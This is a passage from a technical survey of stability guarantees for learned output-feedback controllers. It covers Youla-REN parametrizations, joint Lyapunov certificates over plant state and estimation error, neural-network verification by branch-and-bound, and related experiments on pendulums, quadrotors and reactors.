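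The failure also depends on the choice of observer. The sensor in this example measures the state exactly, so an observer that used the measurement directly, x̂⁺ = 0.5|y| + u − η, would give an innovation of exactly 2 at every step, and both runs would settle at −11/3. This fix would not work with sensor noise, because the innovation would again depend on x.

### What remains, and how to restore contraction

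Whatever the control does, the example satisfies |e⁺| ≤ 0.5|e| + |w|, so the error ends up no larger than 2|w|. For w = 2 this bound is 4, which limits the control to between −17.5 and 0 and keeps x within 31 of zero in the long run.

Barbara and colleagues prove the general version. If the base loop and the observer are contracting and Lipschitz and the observer is exact without disturbances, then for every contracting and Lipschitz Q, two trajectories with the same inputs approach each other until their distance is at most a constant times the largest disturbance. The disturbed motion therefore stays in a tube around the undisturbed one, with a radius proportional to the disturbance. Inside the tube, the loop may behave as differently as the two runs above. Without disturbances, trajectories converge even if the first estimate is wrong, as in the runs with w = 0. Known inputs such as η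 do not widen the tube because the observer receives them too. They therefore advise estimating disturbances as well as possible and passing the estimates on as known inputs.

The loop is contracting again if Q has a small enough Lipschitz constant μ. Let γ be the largest factor by which a change in the correction ũ can change the innovation. The loop is contracting and Lipschitz if μγ < 1, which is the incremental small-gain condition. In the scalar example, changing u by δ changes x and x̂ by at most 2δ each, so γ is at most 4 and a slope below 1/4 is enough. The slope of 5 that produced two outcomes is 20 times this limit.

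Model error creates the same loop even in a linear plant. The pendulum system stayed stable for a true gravity coefficient of up to 1.47 when its observer assumed 1. With ũ = g(φ − φ̂) and g positive, that limit falls to (50 + g)/(34 + g), which is 1.12 for g = 100. So the claim that every g is safe holds only for an exact model.

### Experiments

All three experiments of Barbara and colleagues are simulations, and the Youla parameter is a REN in each, a combination they call the Youla-REN.

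The first plant is nonlinear, with two of three state variables measured and noise on both state and sensors. The cost function penalizes control effort, heavily above a limit, and does not reward stability, so u = 0 minimizes it. Barbara and colleagues call the loop unstable under that policy, but the plant's equations show that the origin is locally stable and that large states escape. The trained Youla-REN achieved a much lower cost than the base controller, kept the loop stable, and kept the control mostly within the limit.

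The theorem covers this experiment on a bounded region at most. The base loop converges from every starting point, but contraction as the paper defines it requires a single constant that bounds the overshoot relative to the distance between starting points. If the first state variable starts at X and the others start at zero, the second rises to X²/4 before it decays, so no constant works for all X.

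The second experiment uses a linear plant from a 1978 paper by John Doyle, for which the optimal LQG controller can be arbitrarily close to instability. The base controller was an LQG controller designed for a different noise level. The Youla-REN was compared with residual learning, which adds a REN that acts on the measurement y instead of the innovation. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. None of the residual policies came near that cost, and some were unstable during training. Others beat the base controller over the 100-second training horizon but became unstable in longer runs, so a low training cost did not show that a policy was stable.

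The third experiment uses a linearised cart-pole whose pole mass ranges from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumes 0.2 kg. Since the observer's model is wrong, stability depends on the gain condition. Barbara and colleagues place a fixed filter in front of the REN that passes fast signals more strongly than slow ones, because the loop can tolerate more gain for fast signals. The Youla-REN stayed stable over the whole mass range and came close to a time-invariant LQG controller that knew the true mass. A residual policy with an LSTM, a common recurrent network without a stability guarantee, did well for most masses but was unstable for light poles, and the instability appeared only in runs longer than the training horizon. Training unstructured LSTM and feedforward policies did not reliably produce a stabilising controller.

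They also removed one component at a time. A linear Q levelled off at a much higher cost, and dropping the filter raised the cost too. Performance fell most when they fed the REN y instead of the innovation while keeping the gain condition. This residual policy did so much worse because, in the published settings, the combined bound on the filter and the REN at the highest frequencies is only 15, compared with about 3,400 for the Youla policy. The bound is tighter because a correction changes y far more than it changes the innovation.

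Only the first experiment combines nonlinear dynamics, partial measurements and unknown disturbances, and its cost function does not measure whether the tube is small enough to be useful.

### What the method needs in advance

The designer must supply a base controller whose closed loop is contracting and Lipschitz, and a contracting observer that exactly reproduces the true plant when there are no disturbances. For a nonlinear plant, finding this controller and observer is most of the original problem.

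Even a robust controller can fail the first requirement. In the running example, the base control u = −d̂ − x³ made the loop input-to-state stable. With a constant correction ũ = 5, the loop has two stable resting points, x = 0 and x ≈ 1.64, so it is not contracting. However, x still converges to zero with any finite-gain stable Q that acts on the prediction error in p. The control doesn't affect that error, which decays, so the correction decays too.

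A contracting observer is easier to learn than an exact one. *Learning a Contracting KKL-observer with Local Optimal Guarantees* builds its observer from a continuous-time version of the REN, which is contracting for every parameter value. But the map from the observer's internal state to the plant state is learned, so the observer matches the true plant only approximately. The plant also has no control input.

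### Other ways to build stability in

The controller in *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) runs a copy of the plant model on the control signal alone, instead of using an observer that corrects itself from measurements. It passes the difference between the real and predicted outputs to a freely chosen stable operator Q. The plant must be stable or have a known stabilising controller.

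The scalar counterexample has this structure, with w as an input disturbance. It is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees that disturbances whose p-th powers have a finite sum produce outputs and controls with the same property. The theorem doesn't cover a constant w = 2 or ordinary sensor noise, because their p-th powers have infinite sums. Galimberti and colleagues also obtain incremental stability, but only if the controller can measure the input disturbance or reconstruct it one step later.

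They also consider model error. If the gap between the real plant and the model has gain γ_Δ, the loop is stable when Q's gain is below 1/γ_Δ. They concede that γ_Δ would probably be unknown in practice and suggest lowering Q's gain until the loop is stable. That is a sensible tuning procedure, but stability must then be tested on the plant and is no longer guaranteed in advance.

*Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (Furieri, 2026) starts with only a linear gain that stabilises the plant's linear approximation. Every policy in the resulting class makes the equilibrium locally exponentially stable, and the class contains every smooth dynamic state-feedback controller that does so. In a simulated cart-pendulum task with an obstacle, these policies needed fewer training samples and performed better than ordinary networks of similar size. However,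 the scheme needs the full state, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the region of attraction. Training could improve the objective while shrinking that region, unless the designer adds a separate certificate.

Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, work with partial measurements but do not guarantee stability by construction. They train a recurrent network to imitate a computationally demanding predictive controller combined with a Kalman-type estimator. The architecture keeps the network's internal state and its control within fixed bounds, but these bounds alone do not stabilise the plant. During training, a penalty encourages a candidate Lyapunov function for the plant and network to have a weighted average over the next two steps that is below its current value. Training uses the original estimator's state estimates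 in place of the true states. They then check stability statistically on a simulated chemical reactor, using sampled closed-loop runs, and obtain a guarantee that holds with high probability.

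## Certifying plant, controller and observer with one Lyapunov function

Policies that are stable by construction need a base controller and a contracting observer before training starts. Designing the controller and observer separately requires input-to-state stability or contraction of the parts. A designer who has none of these can train the controller and observer freely, then search for one Lyapunov function of the plant state and the estimation error. If a program verifies that function on a set, the loop converges from every starting point in the set, even if either part would perform poorly alone.

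### The term that two certificates leave out

Separate design usually ends with two Lyapunov functions. Suppose V_c(x) decreases along ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where the controller reads the true state, and V_o(e) decreases along the error equation for as long as the plant state stays in some set X. In the joined loop the control is π(x − e), so V_c changes at the rate

∇V_c·f(x, π(x)) + ∇V_c·[f(x, π(x − e)) − f(x, π(x))].

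The controller's certificate makes the part before the plus sign negative, but it doesn't bound the cross term after it. The proof for V_o doesn't bound the cross term either, since it doesn't involve V_c. That proof also assumes that x stays in X, and the only argument for this is that V_c decreases, which the cross term may prevent.

In the running example, V_c = x²/2 falls at the rate x² under state feedback, so a state that starts with |x| ≤ 3 stays there. The observer's function V_o = e²/2 falls at the rate ke². In the joined loop, V_c changes at the rate −x² + x³e. At x = 3 and e = 1 this rate is +18, and the state leaves the interval at speed 6. The matrix-inequality certificate of Wang and colleagues is a V_o of this kind. It assumes a bound on how fast the lumped disturbance changes, and that bound depends on the controller.

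### One function of plant state and error

The joint state ξ = (x, e) combines the plant state x and the estimation error e. A whole-loop certificate consists of a function V(ξ) and a set S around the equilibrium. V is zero at the equilibrium, and everywhere else in S it is positive and decreases along trajectories. S must also be invariant, meaning that no trajectory that starts in S leaves it. Invariance removes the circularity because S bounds the plant state and the estimation error at the same time. The easiest way to get it is to choose S as a bounded set {ξ : V(ξ) < ρ} on which V decreases, since V would have to increase for a trajectory to leave.

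For the running example, try V = (x² + ce²)/2 with a positive weight c. Along the loop ẋ = −x + x²e, ė = −ke,

V̇ = −x² + x³e − cke².

At a fixed x other than zero this is a quadratic in e, and it is negative for every e exactly when x⁴ < 4ck. The ellipse

x² + ce² < 2√(ck)

satisfies that condition throughout, since x² stays below 2√(ck) inside it. It is also a set of the form V < ρ, so every start in it converges.

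The weight c trades room in x for room in e. With k = 10 and c = 1, the ellipse is a disc of radius 2.5. With c = 100 it reaches |x| = 8 but only |e| = 0.8, and with c = 0.01 the other way round. Together, the ellipses for all values of c cover exactly the starts with

|x(0)e(0)| < √k.

The loop converges whenever x(0)e(0) is below k + 1. For k = 10 that limit is 11, but the certificate proves convergence only up to 3.2. The certificate is valid but conservative, more so for faster observers. At k = 100 it proves convergence only up to 10, while the true limit is 101.

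A little of the gap comes from the test x⁴ < 4ck, which requires V to decrease even for errors e outside the ellipse. Checking V̇ only inside the ellipse raises the limit from 3.2 to 3.4. The rest of the gap comes from the shape of V, because V̇ is negative wherever x and e have opposite signs, but the ellipse is symmetric and cannot extend only in those directions.

A Lyapunov function of another shape closes the gap completely. Set ζ = x/(1 − xe/(k + 1)). While xe < k + 1, the loop becomes ζ̇ = −ζ, ė = −ke, and (ζ² + e²)/2 falls along every trajectory. A trajectory that starts with xe < k + 1 stays in that region, because xe remains constant once it equals k + 1. This proves convergence from every starting point with xe < k + 1, which is the exact limit. But finding ζ requires solving the loop exactly, which is rarely possible for nonlinear loops, and this is one reason to train a network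 as the Lyapunov function.

The joint quadratic certificate still works when the plant state weakly affects the error. With the model error from earlier, ė = −ke + εx, the function e²/2 no longer decreases for every x, so it no longer certifies the observer by itself. In the joint V̇, the new term cεxe only changes the condition to (x² + cε)² < 4ck. For k = 10, c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the radius of the certified disc shrinks from 2.515 to 2.513.

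### Checking the condition on a box

For a trained network nobody can work out V̇ by hand, so a program has to check it. Programs of this kind accept simple regions such as boxes, whereas S depends on V. Yang and colleagues found a way round this in discrete time. They take a box B around the equilibrium and let S be the points of B where V < ρ. The program then checks that every ξ in B satisfies one of two conditions:

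- V(ξ) ≥ ρ, so ξ is outside S and the certificate makes no promise about it.
- The next state ξ⁺ is in B, and V(ξ⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(ξ) for a fixed κ > 0.

A trajectory that starts in S then stays in S, because it remains in B with V below ρ, and each step reduces V to at most 1 − κ times its previous value.

Earlier methods required the decrease condition to hold on the whole box, then took the largest set V < ρ that fits inside. The condition therefore had to hold even at points from which the loop may leave the box, and for the quadrotor below, Yang and colleagues could always find counterexamples during training. The certified region can also be smaller than necessary. In their example x⁺ = 0.9x on a square, with V = |x|², the new condition certifies the whole square, while the old one certifies only the inscribed disc, which is 79% of the area. In eight dimensions, the inscribed ball would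 fill 1.6% of the cube.

The checking program is α,β-CROWN, which also computed the error bounds for learned KKL observers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The program breaks the whole expression (plant, controller, observer and V) into elementary operations and encloses each one between two linear functions. For example, on the box 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, 0 ≤ e ≤ 1, the product xe lies between e and 2e. Working backwards through the operations, the program combines these bounds into one linear function that lies below the whole expression everywhere on the box. The minimum of this function is easy to compute because a linear function on a box takes its minimum at a corner. If the minimum is positive, the box passes. Otherwise the program cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half, since the bounds tighten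 as the boxes shrink. This procedure is called branch-and-bound.

In the running example, cutting the box into smaller ones completes the proof even with the cruder method of bounding each term of V̇ separately. Take k = 10, c = 1 and the same box. The largest value of V̇ there is −0.975, but the separate bounds add up to −1 + 8 − 0 = 7, which is too loose to prove that V̇ is negative. Halving both sides gives four smaller boxes, and the bound is negative on one of them. Cutting each of the other three into four gives twelve, of which ten pass, and the last two pass after one more round of cutting. The proof checks 25 boxes in all, including the original. Linear bounds need fewer boxes because they account for the same x appearing in several terms, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

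V and its decrease are both zero at the equilibrium, so no box around it can pass with a margin. Yang and colleagues direct the cutting towards that point. The example code of Li and colleagues instead tolerates a violation of up to 10⁻⁶ with κ = 0.1. This proves only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, the tolerance divided by κ, so convergence from there needs a separate local argument.

### The first verified loops with a neural observer

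In 2024 Yang and colleagues were the first to formally verify a neural controller and a neural observer together. Their observer adds a learned correction to a copy of the plant equations, and their policy reads both x̂ and y. The networks are tiny. The pendulum's controller has three layers of eight neurons and its observer has two, while the quadrotor's controller and observer have two layers each. V is a quadratic in (x, e), as in the running example, but it may also contain products of x and e. Its matrix is learned, and V is positive by construction.

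Training alternates between gradient ascent, which finds points in the box that violate the condition, and gradient descent, which changes all the parameters to remove the violations. The loss also includes a term that keeps the weights small, which makes verification easier, and a term that enlarges the set S to include chosen states. Yang and colleagues pick those states from a level set of xᵀSx + eᵀP⁻¹e, where the matrix S comes from the linear optimal controller and P from the Kalman filter. The sum of two separate linear certificates thus serves as a first guess for the joint one.

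They also add a loss on the observer's one-step prediction error. They report that without it, training could easily diverge and the observer could become unstable. The joint condition does not require accurate estimates. When Andrieu and Praly modified the observer for Kokotović's plant, its estimates got worse but the loop was globally stable. The extra loss therefore helps the optimiser find a solution but isn't part of what the verifier proves.

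Only the pendulum's angle is measured, and the motor's torque is limited to mgl/3, a third of the largest gravity torque. A motor this weak can't keep a pendulum from falling if it starts at rest more than 19.5 degrees from upright. Verification took 94 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for a state-feedback pendulum. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observer, because the state-feedback pendulum also had a motor about 24 times as strong and a neural network for V.

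In the other loop, a quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has to stay one metre above the ground. Its four state variables are height, tilt and their rates of change. Its only sensor is a six-ray lidar that measures the distance to the ground along directions up to 27 degrees either side of the body's axis. Each reading is the height divided by a cosine and cut off at five metres. Sum-of-squares programming, an older way to search for Lyapunov functions, cannot handle this sensor model because it is not a polynomial. The joint state has eight variables, and verification took 8.9 hours.

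The box for the quadrotor allows heights within 0.1 m of the target, tilts up to 36 degrees and estimation errors up to half those sizes. If the estimate starts at zero, then e(0) = x(0), so the certificate can only cover starts within 0.05 m of the target height. The certified set is also much smaller than the box. Its volume is 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 10⁻³ for the box, which is equivalent to shrinking each side of the box to 23% of its length.

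### Size and speed since 2024

Removing violations at individual points does not make the verifier's bounds tight, so a loop can be stable and still take hours to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train against the bounds. They cover B with smaller boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and lower these bounds by gradient descent, which works because the bounds are differentiable functions of the weights. During training they split any box that still fails. For the output-feedback quadrotor, the collection grew from 44,032 boxes to 20 million, and 94% of these passed without further splitting. Verification took 0.8 hours when it started from this collection, but had not finished after 12 hours when it started from the whole box.

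The table compares this certified training with the counterexample training of Yang and colleagues.

| Loop | Variables in the search | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, certified training | Boxes checked, certified training | Growth of certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, state feedback | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 12 | 2.1 times |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 134,187 | 2.0 times |
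| Quadrotor, state feedback | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 154 million | 17 times |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 2.7 billion | 164 times |

Some of the saved time goes into training. The output-feedback quadrotor took 2 hours to train instead of 7.5 minutes, which still cuts the total from 9 hours to 2.8. For the output-feedback pendulum the total rose from 8.8 to 11.9 minutes. The 164-fold growth in volume also sounds larger than it is. In eight dimensions it means a region about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and the certified set still fills only 0.1% of the box. (Shi and colleagues list four lidar rays for this benchmark, not six.)

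The last two rows of the table show how much certifying an observer enlarges the search. The output-feedback search needed 18 times as many boxes as the state-feedback one, although its plant has two fewer state variables and it covered a much smaller region, with heights within 0.1 m instead of 0.75 m and vertical speeds within 0.2 m/s instead of 4 m/s. An observer that estimates the whole state doubles the dimension of the search. If each variable needs m slices, a plant with n variables takes mⁿ boxes under state feedback and m²ⁿ with an observer. A quadrotor that moves in all three dimensions has 12 state variables, so the joint state has 24. Three slices for each would make about 280 billion boxes, a hundred times as many as the largest search in the table. Branch-and-bound needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it splits them only where the bounds fail, but the growth is still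 exponential in the worst case. Estimating only the unmeasured variables would reduce the dimension, for the pendulum from four to three.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) speeds up checking at a given problem size. When the linear bound on a box is negative at some corner, it may still be positive on one side of a plane through the box, and that part needs no more work. The method cuts that part off and continues with the smallest box that contains the rest. On 40 benchmark problems from Lyapunov-stable neural control, this reduced the number of boxes from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because clipping itself takes time. Two harder quadrotor problems, which the unmodified verifier did not finish in three days, took 22 and 29 hours with clipping.

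For continuous time, the check needs the gradient of V. It must also confirm that the motion points inwards wherever S touches a side of the box, since a trajectory could otherwise leave through that side while V decreases. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends α,β-CROWN to bound such gradients and chooses its training points near the estimated edge of the region of attraction. It reports certified volumes 5 to 150,000 times those of earlier methods, and verification 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear inequalities.

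No method is likely to be fast on every problem. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, cite a proof that deciding the stability of a loop whose controller contains a single neuron is already NP-hard in general. Their own method replaces boxes with an exact description of each ReLU, whose input v and output y satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0. The search for V then becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints. The method requires a polynomial plant. They extend it to recurrent equilibrium networks, the class of recurrent networks that the Youla policies use.

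Searching for the controller is hard as well. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) prove in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem of stabilising a linear plant with a linear law u = Ky, which computes the input directly from the current measurement. If the controller may contain an observer, the task is easy, because the separation principle lets a designer compute the feedback gain and the observer gain separately by standard methods, an option that joint design gives up.

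### Noise and inexact models

Yang and colleagues' guarantee allows uncertainty only in the initial conditions. It assumes that the sensors have no noise and that the same equations f describe the real plant, the observer's internal model and the loop being verified. If f does not match the real plant, the verified loop differs from the real one.

Some error is tolerable because V decreases with a margin. Li and colleagues state a condition for a disturbance w, which may include sensor noise. The program checks

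V(ξ⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(ξ) + ψ(w)

for all ξ in S and all allowed w, where ψ is a chosen function with ψ(w) ≤ v, and also checks that ξ⁺ stays in the box. If v is at most κρ, no disturbance can push the loop out of S. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually settles at or below v/κ. A model error that raises V(ξ⁺) by at most v has the same effect.

The margin is small when the time steps are short. If V halves every second, κ is 0.007 at the quadrotor's step of 0.01 seconds, so a disturbance may raise V by at most 0.7% of ρ per step. The disturbance also adds variables to the search. With independent noise on six rays, the quadrotor loop would have 14 variables instead of 8.

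Xie and colleagues handle noise statistically. Their recurrent policy has no separate estimate, so their V depends on the plant state and the network's internal state. They simulated 150,000 runs of a reactor with two state variables, temperature and concentration, where the measured concentration has noise of up to 0.04 around a target of 3.5. The Lyapunov condition held at every step of every run, which gives 99.9999% confidence that a new run violates it with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This guarantee requires 145,087 runs regardless of the number of variables, which makes the method attractive where branch-and-bound is too slow.

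But the statement covers only runs drawn in the same way. Each run began after a start-up phase in which the original controller and estimator had brought the reactor close to a steady state. In the running example, such a test could pass even though trajectories that start with a large x(0)e(0) still escape.

Xie and colleagues also tested what the Lyapunov penalty adds to training. They weakened the controller that the network imitates by letting it plan only one step ahead. They then compared this controller with a network trained by imitation alone and a network trained with the extra penalties, using 2,000 starts. All three succeeded from 1,208 starts, only the network trained with the penalties succeeded from another 101, and all three failed from the remaining 691.

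Other recent work relaxes the assumptions that the plant is known exactly and undisturbed, but its controllers read the full state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) replaces the exact model with recorded data and uses dReal to verify a neural controller for a three-state magnetically levitated ball. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows disturbances whose size stays below a function of the state. The estimation error e generally has no such bound, because it can be large while the plant state is zero. A proof for an output-feedback loop would therefore still need e as a separate variable.

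### Cameras

A verifier can handle the lidar because its readings follow a formula. Camera images have no such formula, and Yang and colleagues name images and point clouds as future work. The usual substitute is a second network that generates the image from the state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains this network to reproduce only what affects the control, so that the controller responds to a generated image as it would to the real one. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a random input that represents conditions such as lighting and weather. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds a map from states to images out of geometric operations whose outputs a program can bound.

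All three then treat the sensor as known and compute reachable sets, the states the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. This can show that a vehicle avoids an obstacle for a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't prove convergence. With a learned generator, the result holds for the real camera only to the extent that the controller responds alike to real and generated images, which training can check only on samples. The controllers in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models* and *Stochastic World Models* map each observation straight to an action, so these loops have no observer or estimation error. A single image of a pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, so a whole-loop certificate for a camera-controlled pendulum would have to cover the observer's memory together with the image generator and the plant.
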